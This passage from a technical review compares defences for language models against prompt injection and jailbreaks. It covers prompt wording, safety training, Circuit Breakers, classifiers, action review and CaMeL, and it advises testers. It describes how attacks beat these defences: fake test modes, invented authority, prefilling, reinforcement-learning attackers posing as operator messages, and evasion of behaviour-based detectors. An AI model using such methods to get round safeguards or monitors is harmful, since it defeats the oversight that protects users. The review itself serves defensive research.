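Combining prompt-based defences has had mixed results. Deep and colleagues combined all of theirs with an input filter and found no complete leaks of a secret in 5,000 attacks, although their scoring would have missed encoded or paraphrased secrets. In a static test on Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues found that adding a safety reminder to Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Under adaptive attack, 73% of the requests that beat Spotlighting on Qwen also beat the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared weakness, but the reminder failed on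 60% of all requests, so much of the overlap would be expected even without one.

Deployed products use protective wording too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with and without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) used in Anthropic's consumer chatbot. With the prompt, the share of harmless answers to harmful requests rose from 96.34% to 98.54%, so harmful answers fell by about 60%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.09% to 0.47%. In longer conversations with simulated users who gradually pushed for something harmful, the rate of appropriate behaviour rose from 86% to 99% on child safety but stayed at 91% on election integrity.

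These results come from plain requests and scripted escalation, not from attackers searching for a way past the prompt. Part of the gain may come from the model's reasoning mode, which was always on in the chatbot tests but on in only some of the runs without a system prompt.

Prompt-based defences are useful mainly because they take little work or compute and stop easy attacks. A developer can add one in an afternoon, without retraining, to a model that only another company can modify. Shi and colleagues estimate that Spotlighting adds 100 to 200 tokens to a typical request. Spotlighting can also prevent accidents. Hines and colleagues point out that a model may act on instructions meant for a human reader, such as a line in the supplier's report asking the recipient to confirm a delivery date. Nobody is adapting to the defence in that case, so static results are a fair guide. They are also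 a reasonable guide to attacks copied from the internet, as long as nobody has written one for that particular defence.

### What a tester should check

The first test to run is the same adaptive attack on the undefended model, with the same number of attempts. In Bayoumi and colleagues' ten-attempt test, the safety reminder withstood attack much better on Llama than on Qwen, partly because Llama was harder to break even without a defence.

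The tester should also try reworded versions of the defence, with different symbols, phrasing and positions, because small changes can matter a lot. In a static test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Shi and colleagues put a description of prompt injection in the opening instructions, and the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Placing the description after the untrusted email instead cut this to 63.4%. If only one wording works, the result applies only to that wording and may not hold after another developer edits it.

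A defence written into the prompt may also work less well on a different model. With Spotlighting, static attacks had success rates of 0% to 3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but 13% to 75% on Gemini 2.0. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested protective wording on five models that had to report a logic solver's verified result. The wording cut the average success rate of static injections from 61% to 14%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 1% to 26%. An injection written to counter the wording raised the average to 43%.

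Whoever writes a defence prompt should not tune it on the attacks used for the final score. Hines and colleagues reduced attack success to below 5% by including examples of attacks in the prompt, but they distrusted the result because the examples resembled the test attacks.

Finally, the tester should run harmless tasks and read the results. When Shi and colleagues put their explanation and examples after the email, attacks succeeded less often, but the quality score for summaries of ordinary emails fell from 0.29 to as low as 0.12. With Bayoumi and colleagues' safety reminder, Llama refused 22.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 8.0%. The harmless tasks should include some where the user wants something the defence discourages. For example, a travel assistant told never to share a passport number may be unable to book an international flight.

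## Why defences trained into the model fail under attack

A defence is trained on a limited set of examples, and an attacker can search for inputs unlike any of them. Several trained defences have therefore failed in the same way as protective prompts, even though they don't rely on prompt wording that an attacker can override. Attack success rates against them were near zero for static attacks and near 100% for adaptive ones. Some recent models do much better.

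### What each method trains

*Refusal training* is the usual defence against jailbreaks. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals, and adjusts the model's weights to make the refusals more likely. This makes the model less likely to use its information about a harmful subject when a request resembles those in the training set, but it does not delete that information.

*StruQ* is a defence against prompt injection developed by some of the researchers who later built Meta-SecAlign. Software puts the user's instruction and the outside document into separate slots, marks the slots with reserved tokens, and removes those tokens from the document so that an attacker can't forge the markers. The developers then train the model to follow only the user's instruction, using documents that contain planted instructions.

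Meta-SecAlign's training instead compares a good answer, which ignores the planted instruction, with a bad one, which obeys it. The method, *direct preference optimisation*, uses this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

Loss = −log σ(β × (gain of good answer − gain of bad answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one.

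*Circuit Breakers*, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is mainly a defence against jailbreaks. It changes the model's *internal states*, the lists of numbers that the model calculates between reading its input and choosing its output. If *h*₀ is the original model's state and *h* is the trained model's state for the same text, the loss is roughly:

Loss = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) on harmful text + *b* × ‖*h* − *h*₀‖ on harmless text

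The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and ‖*h* − *h*₀‖ is the distance between them. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the two parts of the loss. The part for harmful answers pushes the model away from the states it used to have when writing them, so that such an answer breaks down partway through. The part for harmless answers keeps everything else as it was.

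Training a model to resist harmful requests can also damage its answers to harmless ones. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that a Llama 3 model with Circuit Breakers gave incoherent answers to 77% of a set of harmless requests, a failure that a test counting only refusals would have missed.

### Training on a list and training against an attacker

These methods differ in what they change, but a separate choice is where the attacks in the training set come from. Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(θ, *x*, *a*) for the loss on task *x* under attack *a*. Training on a fixed list means:

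Choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, *x*, *a*) over the listed pairs of *x* and *a*

*Adversarial training* replaces the list with a search:

Choose θ to minimise the average, over tasks *x*, of the maximum of L(θ, *x*, *a*) over all attacks *a* in a set *A*

The maximum pairs each task with the attack that does the most damage to the current model. In practice, an attack program searches for a strong attack, the developer updates the weights to resist it, and the two steps repeat.

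Suppose a model fails 2%, 3% and 4% of the time under the three attacks on a list, and 80% of the time under a fourth that is not on it. The average failure rate on the list is 3%, so training on those three attacks leaves little to improve. Adversarial training would train the model against the fourth attack if that attack is in *A* and the search finds it.

Both conditions are reasonable for image classifiers. *A* is the set of small pixel changes, and gradients find something close to the worst of them. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that used this kind of training and could not disprove its developers' claims. Nasr and colleagues argue that no other kind of training has a record of meaningful robustness, and that even this kind has one only against the kinds of attack that the search covered. For a language model, *A* would have to include any text, and no program can find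 the worst attack in it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used a different search method to break R2D2, a model trained against GCG, on every request they tested.

### How far the scores fell

Nasr and colleagues achieved high attack success rates against three trained defences. Against Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from about 2% to 96%. For StruQ, they used the developers' test, in which an attack succeeds if the model prints a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task. Their reinforcement-learning attacker wrote text to place before the document and succeeded in every case they tried. The same kind of attacker succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

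Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks presented the attacker's text as a message from the system's operator. StruQ's software stops an attacker from forging the reserved tokens, but ordinary words that read like an operator's message were enough for the attack to succeed. The model had apparently learned to reject the planted instructions it saw in training without learning that only the reserved tokens carry authority.

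Nasr and colleagues conclude that these defences offer no meaningful security against adaptive attacks. That is fair for attackers with their skill and budget, but the training could still have hindered weaker ones. In the June 2026 study by He and colleagues, whose attacks were less effective, attacks on a small Qwen model defended with Meta-SecAlign succeeded no more than 50% of the time, while one of the same attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time against the undefended model. The training may have helped there, but not enough to rely on.

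That study's main result, a rise from 21.7% to 41.8%, is an average over seven defences of four kinds. Only one of the seven, Meta-SecAlign, was trained into the model, so the average should not be read as a result about training. The rise was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 points compared with 20.1.

Ordinary refusal training can fail even more abruptly. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro plain requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model blocked all of them. They then tried three jailbreaks through the developer's own service.

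| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretence that the model is in an unrestricted test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
| Invented identity with special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message and system message |
| Answer begun in advance, with a fake safety check | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the answer |

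DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score dropped by close to 100 points under the attacks Struppek and colleagues used. Yet in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, it was one of the three models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before. The benchmark averaged results over many general-purpose attacks, most of them weak against current models, while Struppek and colleagues used a few that worked. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so the jailbreaks did not make its answers useless.

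Somebody had posted the test-mode jailbreak on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one, so no adaptive search was necessary. A tester who had rerun last year's public jailbreaks would have found the problem in 15 minutes. Fixing it is harder, because the developer can release a better version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

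### Abilities that safety training does not reach

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early and influential explanation of why refusal training fails. A model learns from a much wider range of text, including rare languages and computer codes, than its safety training covers. It can therefore understand a request written in an unusual code without having been trained to refuse it. They call this *mismatched generalisation*.

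They also describe *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests. An attacker can set these aims against each other, for example by giving the model a role in which refusing would be out of character.

The MLCommons results suggest that competing objectives now matter more, at least for the open models tested. Role-play and template attacks had a large effect on these models, while encoding attacks had little. Developers may have extended safety training to common encodings. Some models may also have failed to decode the requests, which would make encoding attacks ineffective even without better safety training.

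The attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also fit this pattern. They used readable language that safety training could easily have covered. Developers want a model to follow legitimate settings and permissions, and a model that can't verify claims about them may also accept false ones. More training examples can teach it to distrust particular claims, but it still can't establish who wrote a message from the text alone.

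### Refusals that depend on the first words

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer to a request *x* is a product:

P(answer | *x*) = P(token 1 | *x*) × P(token 2 | *x*, token 1) × P(token 3 | *x*, tokens 1–2) × …

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of only its first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety-trained models differed from versions without safety training mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Once an attacker gets past the initial refusal, the model writes the rest of the answer much as it would have without safety training.

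The most direct way to exploit this is *prefilling*, in which the service lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Prefilling succeeded 99.6% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as this explanation predicts. However, the other two attacks worked just as well, even though the model wrote the beginning of the answer itself. They may have changed the first few words indirectly, by making compliance seem appropriate, but in that case the defence failed because of how the model interpreted the request.

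Qi and colleagues propose training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that the model learns to recover. Circuit Breakers has a similar aim and acts on the model's internal states throughout an answer. It had a 100% failure rate under the reinforcement-learning attack, which suggests that extending the defence beyond the opening words isn't enough. An explanation based on the opening words also doesn't cover prompt injection, where the model should complete the user's task rather than refuse.

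Whether a tester can use prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer, depends mainly on their access to the model. A hosted chatbot that doesn't let users do this is safe from the simplest version of the attack, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can use it.

### Training examples that cover too few strategies

He et al. argue that defensive training teaches a model to recognise particular styles of attack instead of checking whether an action serves the user's task. StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, drew their training attacks from a small number of templates. One attack that got past this kind of training contained no commands. It described the attacker's goal in the past tense, as though the work were already under way.

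Training a model on attacks written by an adaptive attacker may not protect it against other kinds of attack. He et al. tried this on Qwen3-4B, adding attacks from a reinforcement-learning program to a set of static ones. The program soon found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. After training, a family of attacks absent from the training set succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

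They take this as evidence that the training failed to improve resistance to unseen attacks. Their other results are more favourable.

| | No training | Trained on attacks | Trained on attacks and to reason about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of unseen static attacks, average | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Success of an adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

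The average success rate of the unseen static attacks fell by about 14 points, and the adaptive search also did worse. So the training generalised, though unevenly, and it made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. The last column shows the results when the model was also trained to reason about whether each action followed from the user's request. This helped on all three measures, which suggests that the range of examples is only part of the problem and that a model also has to learn the right thing from them.

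The direct test of whether varied training attacks produce better defenders is less convincing. He et al. rewarded the attacking program for strategies unlike its earlier ones, then trained new defenders on its attacks from each of five phases. An unseen attack succeeded 50% of the time against defenders trained on the first phase's attacks and 20% of the time against those trained on the last phase's. Without the reward, its success rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favour variety, but the final rates are only five points apart, and the large improvement with the reward came from a much worse start.

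### Failed searches and remaining weaknesses

An automated attacker needs some sign that it is getting closer to a successful attack. The work on image classifiers showed that a defence can remove that sign without fixing the weakness. Something similar may have happened with language models, since Meta-SecAlign did fairly well against the gradient-guided attack GCG but failed against a search that used no gradients.

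A simpler explanation is that GCG is a poor attack. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, such as a slight change to a pixel, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing one word with another. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-guided attacks on language models unreliable in general and recommend attacks that rewrite the text directly. If GCG also struggles against the undefended model with the same budget, its failure against the defence is little evidence of hidden signals.

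Attacks in *embedding space* can help separate the two explanations. They adjust the numbers that represent the input inside the model, and the result need not correspond to real words. Wertheizer and colleagues ran such an attack on two 14-billion-parameter models they had trained with their own defence. It succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time. The gradients were therefore still useful, and the models could still produce the harmful behaviour.

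How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can feed in any numbers they like instead of text, which leaves a large gap in the defence. Someone using a hosted service has to find text that works, so a defence that makes such text harder to find gives some protection even though the weakness remains.

### Where training has helped

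Google's work on Gemini in 2025 is an early example of adversarial training on a widely used model. Shi and colleagues ran automated attacks against the model, collected the planted instructions that worked, and trained it to continue with the user's task when it encountered them. They reported better resistance with little effect on ordinary performance. They did not consider the model immune, and recommended combining training with other defences.

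RETA, the defence that He and colleagues built from their findings, combines varied attacks with reasoning about the user's task. They tested it on two small models with six adaptive attacks, using 40 cases per attack. No attack succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other (seven and nine successes in 240). These are good results, but the attacks were not especially strong, since the search succeeded against the undefended Qwen model on only 57.5% of cases chosen for their vulnerability. Also, nobody outside the team had a reason to break RETA, and outsiders have broken many defences that passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

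AnchorRep, from September 2026, is meant to defend against transferred attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between models of the same family when their internal states are more alike. They therefore trained each model to represent harmful requests differently from how another model, the anchor, represents them. The training used 30 harmful requests and no examples of attacks, and it took less than half an hour on one graphics processor.

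After the training, at most 1.1% of about 2,000 attacks developed on other models succeeded against any of the five models tested. The success rate fell most on Mistral, from 36% to 1.1%. On requests from HarmBench, the transferred attacks succeeded only 5.3% of the time before the training and 2.7% after it.

The results against attacks developed on the defended models were more mixed. Across five kinds of attack and five models, the success rate fell in 21 of the 25 combinations and rose in none. But an attack that rephrases requests still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50% without AnchorRep. False refusals rose by about 13 points for one model on one set of harmless requests. AnchorRep thus does what its developers designed it to do, and it also gives partial protection against adaptive attackers, which was not its purpose.

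#### Claude models without external safeguards

The largest reported gains are on commercial models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives prompt-injection results without the extra classifiers that normally protect its products, so the figures are closer to a test of the defences trained into the model. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks for the browser test, with ten attempts per scenario. For the other two tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. Each table cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. All results are with the models' reasoning mode on.

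| | Browser | Operating a computer | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 |

In the browser test, attackers broke 63% of the scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 9% on Opus 5, a difference too large to be chance. The difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is less clear. Attacks succeeded four times as often per attempt on Opus 5, but the number of scenarios broken was similar for the two models, at 11 and nine. The successful attacks on Opus 5 seem to have been more concentrated in a few scenarios than those on Sonnet 5.

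The improvement may be smaller against an attacker who adapts to the new model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the attacks in its browser test came from testing Claude Opus 4.7 and were then applied to newer models. If the July test used the same attacks, the browser column measures resistance to transferred attacks. Opus 4.8 would then be at a disadvantage because it is the model most closely related to Opus 4.7. The coding attacker had also trained on earlier models.

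The computer test is better evidence on this point, because Anthropic says the attacker was optimised directly on the test cases. The attacker's success rate fell from 7.14% to 0.54%. The test had only 14 scenarios, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the other two tests also showed an improvement.

Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to a particular kind of training. Letting the model reason before acting doesn't seem to explain it alone either. With reasoning on, Opus 4.8 did worse in the browser (31.5%, against 17.8% with it off) but better in coding (7.03%, against 17.44%). The model that He and colleagues built had been trained in what to reason about, which may explain why reasoning helped it more consistently.

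An earlier Anthropic browser test used a different attacker with 100 attempts per environment, so its results aren't directly comparable with these figures. In that test, Anthropic reported model-only attack success rates of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The higher rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't by itself show that security has declined.

The September card also reports the lowest rate so far on Gray Swan's set of reused attacks: 1.0% of attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. This rate doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone, because Anthropic's safety classifiers passed 23% of the runs to Opus 4.8. Four attacks succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The same card reports a rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, up from 2.0% in July. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks in between, and the model's weights had not changed,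 so the increase reflects the new test conditions.

### Whether larger models lose less

A larger model might be better at recognising what an attacker is doing, or it might be open to more attacks because it can decode more disguised requests. Wei and colleagues gave an example of the second, in which a coded request worked on a strong model but failed on a weaker one that couldn't read the code.

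Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested two families of open models, ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. They counted only failures on items the model got right before the attack, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes would not count against it.

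Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. In judging film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

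Safety training changed this. Among the safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models, each model resisted jailbreaks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each training example. In their own adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more computing overall, because each example takes more computing to process.

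The researchers then asked how much extra computing an attacker needs when the defender trains for longer. The relationship was roughly:

Attacker's computing = *k* × (defender's computing)^*s*

Here the attacker's computing is the amount needed for a 2% success rate. For every model studied, *s* was below 1, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computing. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who did four times as much adversarial training would only double the computing the attacker needed. But *k* was higher for larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model could eventually take more computing to attack than to defend.

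That is a long extrapolation from small classifiers and a few automated attacks. The equation also leaves out how far each side can reuse its computation. A developer trains the model once to protect every user. The attacker in this study searched again for each item, but a real attacker with a universal jailbreak would only have to search once.

More recent results conflict on whether more capable models resist attack better. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Smaller models also had much larger drops than bigger ones in the MLCommons test. But Claude Mythos 5 was about 30 times as easy to attack in the browser as the less capable Sonnet 5, and a copied jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro despite its size.

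Size probably makes safety training more effective without being a substitute for it. Comparing commercial models can't settle this, because companies rarely publish model sizes and may train each version differently. A fair test would give a small and a large model from one family the same safety training, then develop attacks against each separately with the same budget. Reusing the small model's successful attacks on the large one would measure how well those attacks transfer, and make the large model look safer than it is.

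## Adding filters and action limits, then retesting

A team that finds a large drop in score can retrain the model, put filters around it, or restrict what it can do. Retraining requires access to the weights, so a company that rents a model usually has only the other two options. The choice also depends on what the attacker wants. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually wants the harmful answer itself, so filtering answers can help, but limiting the model's tools mostly doesn't. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually needs the model to send, delete or pay for something, and software outside the model can block that action.

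### What filters stop, and what they cost

A filter scores each piece of text for how likely it is to be harmful or an attack, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters for prompt injection. Three are small classifiers trained on ordinary text and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The adaptive search had access to the filter's score after each attempt, which most real attackers would not have.

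| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced even the static attack's success, so a test that takes little effort to run would have shown they were weak. PIGuard would have passed that test and did best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it installed. Ma and colleagues saw similar losses with PIGuard and Protect AI, and explain that these filters remove harmless content the agent needs along with planted instructions.

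Many of the planted texts that got through looked like routine office notes, such as a policy requiring some administrative step. A filter that blocked them would also block a lot of genuine notes. The problem is worse when the user asks the model to follow whatever instructions a document contains. Ma and colleagues compared requests that spell out an action, such as a change of address, with requests like "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time on the fully specified requests and 54.2% on the open-ended ones. An item planted in a to-do list doesn't have to look like an attack, because the list is supposed to contain instructions.

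Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text. Attacks are usually rare, so even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged text is harmless. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents a month and 100 of them contain attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless documents, so only about one in 112 flagged documents will contain an attack. A filter's catch rate therefore means little without its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and two filters' catch rates can be compared only at the same false alarm rate.

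### Checks that depend on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON look for a change in the model's behaviour instead of suspicious wording. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the suspect text. Nasr and colleagues tested it by trying to make a model classify spam when the user had asked it to judge sentiment, or the reverse. Their attack redefined the user's task without stopping the model from repeating the word. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one.

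MELON relies on its second run, with a neutral request, to expose a planted instruction. Once the attack program was given this information, it wrote planted text that called for the harmful action only under the user's real request, so the second run did not reveal the attack. Keeping the neutral request secret would not have been enough to stop the attack, which usually succeeded even when the program had no information about the defence.

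Both checks rely on one particular sign that a model has been hijacked. They may still catch attackers who don't know about them, but a tester should assume the method will become public.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence for filters comes from jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to generate thousands of harmful and harmless examples, including disguised and translated ones, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other scores the answer as the defended model writes it and can stop it partway through.

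The developers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical to deploy.

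A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and about 24% to computing costs. On automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to below 5%. Those attacks included techniques absent from the classifiers' training, but nobody had developed them against this version. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the earlier version, so the two sets of results don't show that a single filter is both secure and unobtrusive.

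Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came closer to testing both on the same system. They first found that attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or have the model answer in code that looked innocent without the question. Their new classifier therefore judges each answer together with the conversation that produced it. To save computing, a *probe*, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal states, first scores all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

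Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got substantial answers to all eight.

Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, a rate almost four times as high. At the older rate, testers would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably better, but one weakness is too few to show by how much.

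Participants in the bounty programme found no attack on an intermediate version of the filters that worked fully on every question. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty programme can miss attacks that exist. Still, attackers have needed days to get past these filters, while an ordinary safety-trained model may be broken in minutes. Evading the filters can also make the model less accurate. Two attacks that beat the older design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

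### The same model with and without safeguards

Publishing results with safeguards off and on shows readers what the safeguards add. Anthropic did this in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5 in its browser test. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, across 11 of the 129 scenarios. No attempt succeeded with *auto mode*, which combines probes that check incoming material for planted instructions with a classifier that can block the model's actions.

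Zero successful attacks out of 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule of three. The results for the older Claude Opus 4.8 are better evidence that auto mode works, because that model was much easier to attack. Attackers succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with them.

The July system card doesn't say whether the red-teamers wrote their attacks with auto mode switched on. If they didn't, the comparison shows only how well auto mode stops attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and an adaptive attacker might succeed more often. The table also leaves out how many legitimate tasks auto mode interrupted.

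Anthropic's other tests used the probes without the action classifier, and the defenses helped less. In coding, the probes cut the number of scenarios broken on Opus 5 from 13 to 4 out of 40. In computer use, 1 of 14 scenarios was broken with or without the probes. For Opus 4.8, that number rose from 7 to 8 with the probes, although fewer individual attempts succeeded. The action classifier may account for much of the improvement in the browser, but confirming that would require testing each layer alone.

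Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. OpenAI's automatic review of actions cut attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. If attacks transfer best within a model family, the test was harder for the Claude models than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

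### When two filters are better than one

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% will get past both. The correct calculation is:

Share missed by both = share missed by filter A × share of those that filter B also misses

Out of 1,000 attacks, filters A and B each miss 100. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the 100 attacks that A misses, so ten attacks, or 1%, get through both. If B misses half of those 100, 50 get through. If the two filters miss the same attacks, all 100 get through and the second filter adds nothing. B's miss rate when tested alone is 10% in all three cases.

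Separately developed filters can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each filter misses 82% of them. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Both would miss 1% of attacks if their errors were independent across all attacks, but they miss about 6.8% if their errors are independent only within each group.

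The average is even less relevant against an adaptive attacker, who can look for the overlap and keep using what they find there. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got through combinations of filters as well as single ones. Adding filters also increases false alarms. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 2% if their errors are independent.

Anthropic says auto mode's two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. That difference is a good reason to expect the layers to miss fewer of the same attacks than two similar text classifiers would. It doesn't show that their failures are statistically independent, since a planted instruction that looks like part of the user's job could get past both.

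Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between some of their filters. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. So a filter that uses different information can add more protection than a second one of the same type, even if it is no better on its own.

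To judge a second filter, a reader needs to know how it does on attacks that beat the first. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' attempts with different layers switched on. About 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with the output classifier added as well. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had let through. An attacker working directly on the complete system could have chosen attacks that the output classifier would stop less often.

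### Limiting what the model can do

The simplest limit is to ask the user before each action, which works only if the user reads the request. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of such requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People working on their own projects might be more careful than paid testers, but the testers also got worse as the number of requests grew.

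CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead puts some actions out of the attacker's reach. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague, Priya. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Priya. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no access to tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it can also check rules such as a ban on sending private data to outsiders.

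If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger, only the second model reads it. That model may try to obey, but it can only return a strange summary. The program has no step for emailing a stranger, and nothing in the notes can add one. This holds however clever the planted text is and however badly the second model behaves, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the first model sees only trusted text.

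The guarantee covers the list of possible steps, and an attacker can still do harm within it:

- The summary sent to Priya can be false. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, explains, an injection can still change the value of a variable.
- If the program takes Priya's address from the notes, an attacker can replace the address. Only a suitable rule about where data may go would stop the email.
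- If the program contains a choice, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, create a reminder", planted text can influence which branch runs.

CaMeL also does nothing about jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

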